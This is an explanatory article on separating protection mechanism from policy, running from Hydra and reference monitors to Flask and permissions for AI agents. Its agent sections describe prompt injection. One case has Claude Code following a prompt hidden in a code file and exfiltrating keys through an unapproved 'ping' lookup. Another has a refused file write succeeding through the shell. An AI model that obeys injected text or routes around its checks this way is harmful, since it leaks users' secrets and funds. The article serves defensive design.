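# Protection mechanism and security policy: from the Hydra operating system to permissions for AI agents

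## Access control and tool-using agents

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may take actions such as reading a file, running a command, sending data over a network or withdrawing money from an account. Any machine or service that several parties share needs some form of it. Designers often separate policy from mechanism. A *policy* is the set of access decisions, or the rules that produce them. A *mechanism* is the part of a system that enforces those decisions, whatever they are. In 1974 William Wulf and colleagues built Hydra, the core of an operating system, on this separation.

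The separation of protection mechanism from security policy has become an issue again with AI agents, programs in which a language model sends mail, edits files or makes payments to carry out a request in ordinary language. An agent decides its steps as it goes, partly from text that strangers have written, so it is not obvious that mechanism and policy can still be separated.

### Kernels, processes and rights

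An operating system lets many programs use one computer. Its core, the kernel, has unrestricted access to the hardware. A process is a running program with its own region of memory, so starting the same program twice creates two processes. A resource is anything a process uses or consumes. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) gives processor time, disk space and information as examples. The kernel shares these resources among processes and presents them in more convenient forms, such as files instead of raw disk. According to course notes from Harvard, much of a modern kernel's code exists to stop processes from breaking the rules of sharing, if only because processes have bugs.

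Arpaci-Dusseau's *Mechanism*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook, describes how the hardware helps by running in two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they cannot access the whole machine. To do something beyond its own memory, such as opening a file, a process makes a system call. A special instruction switches the processor into kernel mode, the kernel performs or refuses the operation, and another instruction switches back to user mode. The kernel can therefore check requests before acting on them.

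A protection mechanism checks for access rights, also called permissions. A right allows one subject (a user or a process) to perform one kind of operation on one object (a file, a device, or another process). Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish rights from authority, which is the full set of effects a program can cause, whether through its own rights or through other programs that act for it. For example, one process may have the right to read the system's password file while a second does not. If the first sends copies of the text to the second, neither breaks a rule, but the second can learn everything in the file and so has authority to read it without having the right to.

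A kernel can look up a program's rights in a table but not its authority, which depends on how other programs behave. An analyst who knows nothing about that behaviour has to assume that every program is hostile, which gives a safe but often very loose bound on authority.

The gap matters even on an ordinary desktop. A game of Solitaire, in Miller and Shapiro's example, needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game to one file. On the common systems of 2003 it ran with all of its user's authority instead, so it could have searched the user's mail for something worth selling, and the operating system would have been working exactly as specified. Authority of this sort, which a program has because of whose account it runs under and uses without naming any particular right, goes by the name of ambient authority. (Capabilities, which are unforgeable references that carry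 their own rights, are one remedy; the danger has its standard illustration in the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it holds legitimately.)

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Most systems of the time guarded only against accidents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered the harder case of a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who can write and run their own programs. Keeping outsiders off the machine doesn't stop such a user, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the execution of programs.

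Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and entries such as "read" or "execute". Anderson set three criteria for an implementation.

- It must be tamper-proof. A checker whose list of rights any user can edit protects nothing.
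- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, such as printer drivers, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. A checker of a few thousand instructions might qualify, whereas nobody can establish that one spread through an entire operating system works in every case.

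Anderson applied the criteria to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitoring. But a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always in force. GCOS III as a whole did not qualify as a reference monitor either. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several teams had already broken in, so it was not tamperproof. Anderson thought that much the same was true of every other system then on sale.

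Complete mediation is a more general form of the requirement that the check always run. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define it as the rule that a system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of storing the result of a check to save time later. If a file's owner withdraws a colleague's right to read it at noon, a program that checked the right at eleven and stored the result must not keep reading the file.

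Least privilege, another of their principles, holds that every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Solitaire, for example, would have access only to its window, the user's clicks in it and its one saved game. Miller and Shapiro point out that the principle could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the two can differ greatly, because a program with very few permissions can still cause a great deal of harm through other programs that act for it.

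The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. The Department of Defense introduced the term into its criteria partly to cover systems whose checking code was too large or complex for the complete analysis Anderson required. On a typical office machine, the kernel and the login program belong to the base. A spreadsheet does not, because a faulty one can ruin its own user's figures without exposing anyone else's files. According to the criteria, the base enforces a policy correctly only if its mechanisms work and administrators enter the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. Even a flawless mechanism will enforce a wrong clearance if someone enters one, and this limitation will matter for agents.

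Checking a right and granting it were separate matters from the start. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, listed an authorization mechanism as a separate requirement from the monitor. The authorization mechanism gives the system each user's clearance and need to know, and the monitor only keeps programs within those limits. Anderson expected the authorizations to change often, which would not require changing the monitor.

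### How a tool-using agent works

A language model by itself only takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and returns probabilities for the next one. It becomes an agent that can act on the world when it is combined with a set of tools and an agent runtime, the ordinary software around the model.

The runtime first assembles a context, the text the model works from, which contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model then produces more text, which may include a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments. A call to a payment tool, for instance, might supply an amount and an account number. The runtime recognises the call, executes it and adds the result to the context as text. The model reads the longer context and produces either another call or a final answer. The loop repeats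 until the task is done or something stops it.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the tool call to a system call, since both are a fixed interface through which a program reaches resources outside itself. An operating system treats a running program as possibly hostile. According to Li and colleagues, agent products were instead developed treating the model as a cooperative part, so by default its output runs with the user's full authority. The title refers to ring 0, the most privileged level of a processor. Approval prompts and sandboxes, which confine a program to a limited environment, do narrow that authority at the agent's boundary. In experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that access checks were built into individual tools. This violated complete mediation, because a file write that the file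 tool refused succeeded through the shell, the tool for running commands.

### Why prompt injection is possible

When a tool returns a web page or an email, the text enters the same context as the user's instructions, and the model receives both as one stream of tokens. The runtime can label the returned text, but the labels are also tokens, and how the model responds to them depends on its training.

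Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker writes text that steers the agent towards the attacker's goal and leaves it where the agent will read it. The attacker needs no password or access to the model.

Older systems have firmer defences against a similar problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, gives two examples. Processors can mark regions of memory as data that must never run as code. Databases accept prepared statements, which fix the command in advance and leave slots for values, so a value typed in by a stranger cannot become a command. Language models have no such slot, and although developers have tried explicit delimiters between instructions and data, persistent attackers have kept getting past them. The paper conjectures that such attackers will always get past any defence that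 relies on the model itself.

People give agents loose requests and expect them to fill in the details from manuals, tool descriptions and the documents involved in the task. A rule against following any instruction in retrieved text would therefore block much of the work people want done.

A case from the same paper combines prompt injection with excess authority. An attacker hid a prompt in a code file. When Claude Code read the file, it followed the prompt, collected secret keys from another file and ran `ping`, a command that tests whether a remote computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly let `ping` run without it. `ping` first looks up the remote computer's name, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server. Permission to run a harmless-looking diagnostic therefore gave the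 agent the authority to send out any secret it could read.

### The electricity bill

Suppose a user has an assistant with mail, file and payment tools. The user asks it to pay this month's electricity bill and send the receipt to Alice. The mailbox contains the bill and a message that names a different bank account for the payment.

The assistant first searches the mail, and the runtime returns both messages as text. The model must then fill in the arguments of a payment call. If it copies the account number from the bill, the electricity company gets its money. If it copies the number from the other message, the money may go to a thief. Both calls have the same form, and both come from an assistant that the user has allowed to read mail and make payments. A check that tests only whether the assistant may use the payment tool will allow both calls.

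The assistant can't disregard everything in the mailbox, because it needs the bill to know how much to pay. Electricity companies also sometimes change banks, so a message saying so could be true. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes a useful distinction between influencing a decision and granting authority. The bill may supply the amount, but a message cannot approve a new payee just because it has entered the agent's context. To apply this distinction, somebody has to decide what each source may influence, and the system has to know those rules and where each piece of text came from.

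Part of the job needs no judgment. A small program between the model and the bank could refuse any transfer to an account not on a list, however persuasive the message was. Such a program could plausibly meet all of Anderson's criteria, but it could not check whether the list was right. If the company really has changed banks, the program will block a payment the user wanted. If the list comes from the model's own reading of the mailbox, it may already include the thief's account. The receipt example raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since "Alice" has to be matched to one address and "the receipt" to one file.

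Designers of conventional software mostly settle such things in advance. An Android app does a fixed set of tasks, and its developer chooses which of the system's predefined permissions it will request. A user gives an agent its task in ordinary language, and the details emerge as the agent works. Anderson could assume that an external authority had already cleared the user, so the monitor only had to consult a list. The assistant's runtime has no such authority to specify which account belongs to the electricity company this month. Can a designer still separate the part that enforces limits on this assistant from the part that decides what it may do?

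## Protection and security in the Hydra operating system

A group at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hydra in the early 1970s as the kernel for an experimental computer. In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) summarized its approach to access control as "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". The kernel supplied the means of limiting access, and the people who built systems on it decided who got which access. Wulf and colleagues did not promise that these systems would be secure, since that depended on the policies people chose, such as the use of passwords, and on the reliability of the programs that handled protected data.

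### The case for separation

Hydra ran on C.mmp, a machine that connected up to sixteen minicomputers to one shared memory. Few such machines existed, and nobody yet knew which schedulers, file systems or debugging tools would suit them. The designers wanted users to be able to write these facilities as ordinary programs and to run competing versions side by side. On most systems, adding a facility meant changing the privileged kernel. *The Hydra System*, a chapter of Levy's textbook on capability-based computers, states that any error in the kernel can make the whole system fail.

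Wulf and colleagues thought that existing systems were hard to adapt partly because they mixed mechanisms with policies. For example, in a scheduler that always runs the shortest job first, switching the processor from one program to another is a mechanism, and choosing the shortest job is a policy. If the kernel does both in the same code, a laboratory that wants urgent jobs to go first has to rewrite the kernel. They argued that separating the two leaves such decisions to the higher-level system designer, who ought to make them.

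Hydra's designers credited the argument to Brinch Hansen (1970), in *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System*. He complained that operating systems were designed around rigid assumptions about one mode of operation, which made them hard to modify when new needs arose. He proposed a kernel that concentrated on running parallel, cooperating processes and left matters such as scheduling and resource allocation to other programs.

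Protection had to stay in the kernel. *Overview of the Hydra Operating System Development* (Wulf, Levin and Pierson, 1975) explains that once file systems and schedulers are ordinary user programs, only the kernel can keep one program from damaging another. The paper gives "no policy" as the other property the kernel had to have. Users could not set for themselves any rule that the kernel imposed on the use of the processor or memory.

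### Objects and capabilities

Everything a program can use in Hydra is an object, including files, pages of memory, devices and other programs. Each object has a name, which is a 64-bit number that no other object ever shares. Its type determines which operations apply to it, and its representation holds its data and any references to other objects.

Most systems of the time protected a fixed list of things, such as files and memory, against a fixed list of accesses, such as reading and writing. Hydra lets any user create a new type of object and write the procedures that serve as its operations, and the kernel then protects objects of that type just as it protects files.

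A program can reach an object only through a capability, which consists of the object's name and a list of rights. Capabilities sit in a part of each object that only the kernel can change, so a program cannot forge one or add rights to one it already holds. Discovering an object's 64-bit name does not help an intruder, because no program can refer to an object by its name alone.

Programs refer to objects by small integers. Each running program has a *local name space*, a numbered list of the capabilities it may use at that moment, and requests an object from the kernel by its slot number, such as slot 3. It can also give a path, such as slot 1 of the object in slot 3, if the capabilities along the path carry the rights that permit each step. It cannot use an object that no such path reaches. The program must also specify which capability it is using, so it has no ambient authority. A game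 of Solitaire on Hydra could use the window and the saved game that its caller had passed to it, along with whatever its author had built in, but it could not search the user's mail.

A procedure is an object containing code and the capabilities that the code needs every time it runs. When a program calls a procedure, the kernel creates a new name space for that call and deletes it when the procedure returns. A user's rights therefore do not follow the user from one program to the next. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) presents this as a form of least privilege, since each procedure can run with only the rights its job requires.

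### How a call changes rights

Some of the objects a procedure needs are not known until someone calls it. A printing procedure, for example, has to print whatever the caller supplies. For each object the caller supplies, the procedure's list of capabilities contains a template that describes the capability that will fill the slot. The template gives the type of object the procedure accepts. Its "check-rights" field gives the rights the caller must have to the object, and a separate field gives the rights the procedure will have.

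When a program calls a procedure and passes it a capability, the kernel works through these steps:

1. It compares the type of the object with the type in the template. If they differ, it refuses the call and returns an error code.
2. It checks that the caller's capability includes every right in the check-rights field. If one is missing, it refuses the call.
3. It writes a new capability into the procedure's name space. This refers to the same object but carries the rights that the template specifies.
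4. It suspends the caller's name space and starts the procedure. When the procedure finishes, the kernel deletes the new name space and restores the old one.

Because of the third step, a procedure can have more rights over an object than the program that passed the object to it. The designers called this rights amplification. The caller gains no rights, because its own capability doesn't change and the stronger one exists only in the procedure's name space.

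Wulf and colleagues compared the arrangement to a telephone repair. A customer who is not allowed to repair the telephone can call a repairman, who has a general right to repair telephones but no access to this one until the customer lets him in. Similarly, in Hydra the template supplies the extra rights and the caller supplies the object. A caller cannot direct the procedure to an object for which it holds no capability, which removes one of the usual ways of tricking a confused deputy.

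Amplification would be dangerous if anyone could write a template that granted extra rights over anything. *The Hydra System* explains that only a program that holds a capability for the type itself can create an amplifying template for objects of that type. Other procedures use plain templates, which check the type and the rights and then pass the caller's rights on unchanged. In *HYDRA/C.mmp* (1981), Wulf, Levin and Harbison, three of the designers, gave the example of a compiler, which needs to read the file it receives but needs no more rights than its caller has.

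### The shared bibliography

The 1974 paper illustrates this with a researcher who keeps an annotated bibliography on a computer and has written good programs for maintaining it. He decides to let colleagues and students use the programs, both on his bibliography and on new ones of their own. He wants nobody else to be able to erase his bibliography. Some of his annotations concern papers by these colleagues, so he wants to choose who reads them. He also worries that a careless change could ruin the structure of the data. His employer may want to sell the programs, so he wants nobody to be able to copy them or work out how they store data. His colleagues will not want him to read or erase the bibliographies they create.

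An ordinary file system handles this badly because permission to read or write a file covers the whole file. Anyone allowed to read the references can also read the annotations, and a curious user can dump the contents and work out the format. If a colleague has permission to add an entry, nothing prevents them from corrupting the rest of the file.

In Hydra, the researcher creates a new type, the bibliography. Each bibliography contains a single capability for an ordinary file that holds its entries. He then writes four procedures to update a bibliography, print it, print it without annotations, and erase it, and assigns one right to each procedure. Wulf and colleagues drew an example with three users and five bibliographies, B1 to B5. The users' rights are as follows.

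| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | update, print, print without annotations, erase | update, print without annotations | none | none | none |
| User 2 | none | print without annotations | update, print, erase | update, print, erase | none |
| User 3 | print | none | none | update, print | update, print, erase |

User 1 can add entries to B2 but cannot see its annotations, a combination that read and write permissions on one file cannot express. User 3 has the right to erase bibliography B5 but cannot erase it, because erasing also requires a capability for the erase procedure, which user 3 lacks.

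None of the three can read the underlying file, because bibliographies have no read operation and a user's capability for a bibliography does not carry the right to reach the file inside. The print procedure can reach it because its template amplifies the rights it receives. Nobody can damage the structure of the data by writing to the file directly, either, though Wulf and colleagues make this last point conditional on the update procedure working correctly. The kernel ensures that every change goes through that procedure but cannot check whether an update is correct, so the researcher's code becomes part of the trusted computing base for anyone who relies on a bibliography.

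The colleagues' remaining worry is about the researcher. His procedures can open only a bibliography that a caller passes to them, but during the call they have amplified rights over it. A dishonest print procedure could keep a copy of the capability for later use, or copy the annotations into a file that the researcher can read.

*The Hydra System* describes three special rights for such cases. If a caller removes the *modify* right from a capability before passing it to a procedure, the procedure cannot change the object. Removing the *environment* right prevents the procedure from storing the capability anywhere that outlasts the call. Amplification cannot restore either right. The *unconfined* right belongs to the capability for the procedure itself. If the caller removes it, the procedure cannot change any object it brought with it, so it cannot hide a copy of the annotations in one.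 A colleague could remove all three rights and safely print a bibliography. To update one, the colleague has to leave the modify right in place and trust the researcher's code to make the correct change.

These additions go beyond a simple capability, which is a reference that its holder may use and pass on. *Capability-Based Systems*, part of a 1999 paper on the Flask security architecture, notes that Hydra's developers extended the simple capability model because they recognised its limits.

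### Comparing rights without interpreting them

The kernel can enforce "print without annotations" even though nothing in it defines an annotation. Rights are bits in a list, where 1 means that the holder has the right and 0 means that the holder does not. To check a call, the kernel combines the caller's list with the template's check-rights field, using a bitwise AND, which gives a 1 only where both lists have a 1. The call may proceed if

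*caller's rights* AND *required rights* = *required rights*.

With the four bibliography rights in the order update, print, print without annotations, erase, user 1's capability for B2 is 1010. The update procedure requires 1000. The bitwise AND of 1010 and 1000 is 1000, which matches the requirement, so the kernel allows the call. The print procedure requires 0100. The bitwise AND of 1010 and 0100 is 0000, which does not match, so the kernel refuses the call.

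The test is the same whatever the bits stand for, so whoever creates a type decides what its bits mean. Wulf and colleagues' 1981 book describes two ways of designing rights for a file system that offers reading, writing and updating, where updating means doing both while the file is open. The designer can give each operation its own bit, or can use one bit for reading and one for writing and make the update procedure require both. Only the first design allows someone to have permission to read and write but not to update. The difference matters to users, and a designer can switch between the two without changing the kernel.

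Cohen and Jefferson wrote that adding a right to a capability, by changing a 0 to a 1, must never reduce what its holder can do. A program can then safely weaken a capability before sharing it by having the kernel change some of the 1s to 0s, and the kernel doesn't need to know what those bits allow.

Each capability has 24 rights bits. Of these, 16 have fixed meanings and cover operations that the kernel provides for every object, such as copying data out of it or storing a capability in it. The remaining 8 are for the type's creator to define. The designers regarded these sizes as arbitrary, but they limit policy a little. For example, the creator of a type with nine operations could not use the bits alone to grant each operation independently.

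This comparison is the clearest case in Hydra of enforcement without judgment. It would easily meet Anderson's requirement that a checker be small enough to analyse completely, though the kernel around it is far larger. The researcher made the judgments earlier, when deciding that annotations should have their own right and writing a procedure that leaves them out. If a bug in that procedure makes it print an annotation anyway, the comparison still returns the correct result.

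### No owners

In many systems the person who creates a file owns it, and ownership brings privileges such as reading the file, deleting it and deciding who else may use it. Wulf and colleagues agreed that ownership was useful for some security policies, but they left it out of the kernel because building it in would have made other policies impossible. One of these was the policy the researcher's colleagues wanted, under which the author of a program has no special power over the data that other people store using it.

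The table does not show who owns B1. User 1 has the most rights over it but cannot open the underlying file. The person who created it may no longer have any capability for it. The researcher's programs don't own it either, since they can access it only when someone passes it to them.

Hydra's designers objected to strict hierarchies of privilege. If each layer of a system has more privilege than the layer above it, the bottom layer has the most, only because of its position. Wulf and colleagues thought such hierarchies elegant but unworkable as a basis for security. In Hydra, a procedure gets the rights its job needs, which may be more or fewer than the caller's, or entirely different.

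Without owners, everyone who has a capability for an object has some control over it, and those with more rights have more control. Cohen and Jefferson pointed out that someone who keeps all the rights to an object is its owner in practice. They also showed that the kernel's neutrality allows different groups of users to settle disagreements about withdrawing access in different ways. Hydra has no rule that a file's creator may revoke a reader's permission. It was to have one mechanism that revokes access and another, called freezing, that prevents revocation. One group could let creators revoke access whenever they liked, another could guarantee its readers in advance that they would never lose access, and a third could send every attempt at revocation to a trusted procedure for binding arbitration.

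The decision caused problems that the 1981 book lists among those the team had not addressed. Since no one owned an object, it was hard to know whom to charge for storing it. Revocation was harder than in a system that keeps a list of permitted users with each object, because capabilities can spread to many places. One known solution was to make capabilities refer to an intermediate object that someone could later disconnect, and the book expresses a wish that such a scheme had been implemented and used. The revocation policies of 1975 were therefore sound as designs, but the mechanism they depended on was still not fully in place six years later.

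### Scheduling and paging

In *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra*, Levin and colleagues (1975) examined how policies outside the kernel could control three mechanisms: protection, scheduling and paging. Scheduling shares out the processors, and paging moves blocks of memory to and from disk.

The 1981 book by Wulf and colleagues describes how Hydra scheduled processes. Every process had a *policy module*, an ordinary user-level program that set its priority, the length of its turns on the processor and some other parameters. The module then handed the process to a scheduler in the kernel. The scheduler ran the ready process with the highest priority, and processes with equal priority took turns. When a process had used up its allotment or had waited too long for something, the scheduler stopped it and returned it to its policy module. The module could restart the process with new parameters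 or move its pages out of main memory to make room for another. Several policy modules could run at once, each in charge of different processes.

A process sometimes needs to run briefly without interruption, for instance while it changes data that other processes are waiting to use. It can request a guaranteed period from the kernel. The module decides how much time to allot, and the kernel enforces that allotment on both the process and the module. If the module has already allotted enough time, the kernel grants the request and then rejects any attempt by the module to stop the process early. If not, the kernel stops the process and returns it to the module, which can allot more time, restart the process without the guarantee, or leave it stopped.

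Some policy stayed in the kernel. According to Levin and colleagues, its only purpose was to arbitrate between conflicting requests for physical resources, and it did no more than guarantee fairness. Without this policy, there would be no way to settle which processes came first when two policy modules each gave their own top priority, and a buggy module could take over the whole machine.

The later book gives speed as a second reason. A scheduler has to make its decisions quickly, and in Hydra it took too long to switch to a user-level program and back each time. The kernel therefore kept a fixed rule, highest priority first and then turns, and let the modules adjust the numbers that went into it. Hydra's designers called such a mechanism a "parametrized policy". A module can do a great deal by changing priorities and time limits, but it cannot replace the rule. Decisions like this one,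 fixed inside a mechanism where nobody outside can change them, are *residual policy*. By 1981 the kernel's second essential property had changed from "no policy" to "minimal policy", and the designers openly called the separation of policy from mechanism a compromise.

Hydra's protection mechanism also contains some policy. Wulf, Levin and Pierson acknowledged that every user had to accept capabilities. A user who preferred to protect files by checking the requester's identity could build such a scheme, but only on top of capabilities.

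### The designers' later assessment

By 1981 the designers had several years' experience of running Hydra, and much of it supported their approach. People had written several policy modules, which ran side by side and produced significant differences in performance. The rules for defining users, authenticating them and controlling a job's resources had moved out of the kernel. Several directory systems coexisted without interfering with one another, and the people who built them had found it remarkably easy.

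Wulf and colleagues still considered the principle "unassailably sound", but admitted that they had never found a clean way to apply it where users share a resource. They named main memory and disks as the essential cases. The policy for shared disks stayed in the kernel, and a user-level program could set its own policy only by taking over an entire disk, which ended the sharing. This fits what Levin and colleagues had said about arbitration, since something has to choose between two policies that apply to the same disk, and that choice is also a policy.

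They were also unhappy with the connection between the kernel's scheduler and the policy modules, which they said needed a complete rethink. They still believed the two could be both separate and efficient, but had not managed it and had no firm idea how to.

Protected calls were too slow. C.mmp's processors had no hardware support for capabilities, so a program had to call the kernel to copy out an object's data before it could read it. Calling a procedure meant creating a name space, checking each argument against its template and then undoing everything on return. The designers had warned in 1974 that small routines, such as a sine function, would have to go without this protection until hardware improved. In 1981 they blamed the overhead on their implementation rather than the approach, but they never got to build a second version that might have proved it. In practice, programmers used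 protected procedures only where they wanted a change of rights, and divided their programs into fewer, larger pieces than least privilege would suggest.

Even within those pieces, people did not use all the precision the kernel offered. A template could grant a procedure exactly the rights it needed over an object, but most programmers gave their procedures every right because that was simpler than working out which ones were needed. Wulf and colleagues were not sure that this did any harm, since users had to trust the procedures in any case. They wrote that in a future system they would probably drop the choice and have amplification grant all rights automatically.

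## How to tell a mechanism from a policy

In 1975 Levin and colleagues described Hydra's kernel as made up almost entirely of mechanisms. Judging that claim requires a way to tell which parts of a system are policy. The Hydra papers contain no test for this, so the three questions below combine points from those papers with later work on access control.

1. Can someone replace the policy without changing the part that enforces it?
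2. Can the enforcing part do its work without interpreting what the rights mean?
3. Which guarantee survives when a decision is wrong?

Hydra's designers separated policy from mechanism mainly so that people could replace the policy. The question about interpretation comes from Wulf and colleagues' remark that the kernel can detect a forbidden request "without assigning meaning to the individual rights bits".

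The question about wrong decisions comes from their later book, in which Wulf and colleagues assume that any user-level program, including one that sets policy, may contain bugs or be malicious. Some kernel mechanisms therefore exist only to protect everyone else from a misbehaving policy program. For example, no user program may write directly to the registers that control a disk, because a mistake could overwrite any part of memory. Instead, the kernel provides an operation that checks each request before writing to the registers.

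### Four hard cases

On Unix, every file has an owner, and nine permission bits record whether the owner, a group of users and everybody else may read, write or execute it. The bit settings are policy, since the owner can change them at any time without changing the kernel. But the rule that the owner sets them is part of the kernel's code. To let a committee control certain files, a site would have to change the kernel or build something on top of it. The kernel also has to do more than compare bits, because it applies a particular idea of ownership to decide who may change them. Ownership on Unix is therefore residual policy. If an owner makes a private file readable by mistake, the kernel will let everyone read it, but the mistake gives nobody permission to read other owners' files.

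A system can leave ownership to policy instead of building it into the mechanism. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider writes a similar rule as a few lines of a specification that a monitor follows. Whoever creates an object receives a "control" right over it, and only people with that right may grant or remove other people's rights to the object. Someone who wants a different rule can edit those lines without rebuilding the monitor.

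Hydra's built-in fairness rule, which arbitrated between competing policy modules, is harder to classify. The kernel could apply it by comparing numerical priorities, without information about why one process mattered more than another. But no user-level program could replace it, so it was policy. It was also meant to protect everyone else from a module's bad decisions. Keeping some policy in the kernel can therefore make it safe to let other people set the rest.

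Whether a component counts as mechanism or policy can depend on which boundary one is looking at. Wulf and colleagues listed passwords among the policy issues, which is right from the kernel's side. A site can replace passwords with key cards, and the kernel will go on enforcing whatever rights a logged-in user has. If a thief learns Alice's password, the kernel will treat the thief as Alice, but it will still limit the thief to Alice's rights. The login program is a mechanism, though, to the administrator who decides who gets an account, because it compares what someone typed with a stored record in the same way for every account.

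A person who approves requests supplies policy. Suppose a company's payment program holds each payment until a manager clicks "approve". The program is the mechanism, because it waits for the click and does not have to interpret the payment. Interpreting the payment is most of the manager's role. The company can appoint another manager, or substitute a written rule, without changing the program.

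If the manager approves a fraudulent payment, the program will send it unless the payment breaks a rule that the program enforces regardless of the manager's judgment. For example, the program might refuse any payment above a fixed limit, or any payment that the same manager requested. The approval is useless if anyone can change the account number afterward, so the program should also guarantee that it sends exactly the payment the manager saw.

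### Flask: separate programs for deciding and enforcing

In Hydra, who could do what at any moment depended on capabilities scattered among many programs and on the procedures people had written, so no single place held the policy. *The Flask Security Architecture* (Spencer, Smalley and colleagues, 1998) describes an operating system that put access decisions in a separate program. Secure Computing Corporation, the US National Security Agency and the University of Utah jointly developed the system. The Agency later brought the design to Linux as SELinux, which is now part of many Linux systems, including Android.

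In Flask, *object managers* provide services and control the objects involved. The file server, process manager, network server and kernel are all object managers. A separate *security server* makes the access decisions, such as whether Alice may open a file that belongs to Bob.

1. The kernel delivers Alice's request to the file server, together with a label for the program that sent it.
2. The file server looks up the file's label. It sends both labels to the security server, along with the permission that the request needs.
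3. The security server applies its policy and returns a decision.
4. The file server opens the file or refuses.

The labels are plain integers, and only the security server can translate one into the information it represents, such as a user name, a role or a security clearance. The file server works the same way whether the policy concerns clearances or job titles, and the format of this information can change without affecting it. Engineers now commonly call the part that makes the decision a *policy decision point* and the part that carries it out a *policy enforcement point*.

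The prototype's security server combined four policies, based on clearances, types of program and object, user identities, and roles. It granted access only if all four allowed it. Administrators could make many changes by editing a database, and for larger ones they could rewrite or replace the security server.

Some policies need a third answer, "undecided", besides yes and no. A company may require that different people authorize a purchase order and the payment for it. Before an employee has authorized either, the policy does not determine which of the two that person may authorize, because authorizing one will rule out the other. The security server therefore returns two bit strings, one marking the permissions it has decided and the other marking which of those it allows.

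Consulting the security server for every operation would be slow. Spencer and colleagues timed one program sending another a minimal message and getting one back. This took 13.5 microseconds on the original system without Flask's checks, 13.8 when the kernel had the decision immediately available, and 82.5 when it had to get the decision from the security server. Each object manager therefore stores the decisions it receives. A stored decision can remain in use after the policy that produced it has changed, a danger Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about.

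Permissions can persist in less obvious places too. When a program opens a file for writing, Unix checks that it has the right to do so. From then on the open file itself serves as the permission, so the program can keep writing even if the owner later withdraws the right. Spencer and colleagues call these *migrated permissions*. They also occur in capabilities, memory-mapping tables, open network connections and operations already under way.

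When Flask's policy changes, the security server notifies every object manager that may have an outdated decision. Each manager corrects its stored decisions, deals with any migrated permissions and reports back. The change is complete only when all of them have reported. This lets administrators make changes in a required sequence, such as removing everyone's right to alter a purchase order before allowing anyone to approve it.

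If a permission is revoked while an operation is under way, the object manager can abort the operation, restart it so that a new check applies, or let it finish if nothing can delay it indefinitely. The architecture also requires that no untrusted program can delay a revocation, because a program that could would in effect keep its access.

The 1998 prototype did this fully only in the kernel. The other managers could correct their stored decisions, but the team had not yet written the code to revoke their migrated permissions. Revocation was also slow. Breaking one connection took about 1.55 milliseconds, more than a hundred times as long as sending a minimal message, because the kernel had to stop every running thread first.

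Like Hydra, Flask kept the meaning of rights out of the part of the system that enforced them. Unlike Hydra, it also separated holding a right from deciding who may hold it. In Hydra, a program that held a capability could normally pass it on. Spencer and colleagues argue that the special rights that limited this served a specific collection of policies and gave no general way to support others. They also consider Hydra's method of stopping a procedure from leaking data too restrictive to be practical. Flask's kernel still used capabilities, but it checked them against the current policy, so holding one no longer guaranteed access.

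Collecting decisions in one place also means that one mistake can do more damage. A Hydra user who gave a capability to the wrong person exposed only what that capability could reach. A wrong entry in the security server's database could affect every object manager, because a manager that works correctly would still enforce the wrong decision.

### What a stop-only monitor can enforce

A replaceable policy must still be one the mechanism can enforce. Schneider proved a limit on what monitors can enforce when they watch a program's steps and can respond to a violation only by stopping the program. Such monitors include reference monitors, firewalls and most protection built into operating systems and hardware.

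Schneider treats an execution as a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Let *A*(σ) mean that the policy accepts the execution σ. A monitor of this kind can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold.

- The policy judges each execution separately. A program complies if *A*(σ) is true for every execution σ it can produce. The monitor sees only the execution in front of it, so it cannot compare that execution with others.
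- Nothing later can repair a violation. If *A*(τ) is false for a finite execution τ, then *A*(τσ) is false for every continuation σ, where τσ means τ followed by σ. The monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that the program will put it right, because the program might end first.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If *A*(σ) is false, then for some number *i* the policy also rejects the first *i* steps of σ. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to stop the program.

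Policies that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, which means roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. In ordinary access control, for example, the bad thing is someone performing an operation without the right to do so.

Schneider describes monitors as *security automata*, which have states and rules for moving between them. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. If the rule applies only to a secret file, the automaton needs two states.

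| Current state | Program tries to read the secret | Program tries to send | Program tries anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret not read (start) | allow, move to "secret read" | allow | allow |
| Secret read | allow | stop the program | allow |

Suppose a program sends a greeting, reads the secret, does some arithmetic and then tries to send the result. The automaton allows the first three steps and stops the program at the fourth. It needs only one bit of memory and doesn't examine message contents.

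The difficult part is defining "send". Schneider points out that a system may have many ways of sending messages, some buried deep inside it, and that the definition has to cover them all. For example, the developers of a coding agent had missed the name lookup through which `ping` sent secrets out.

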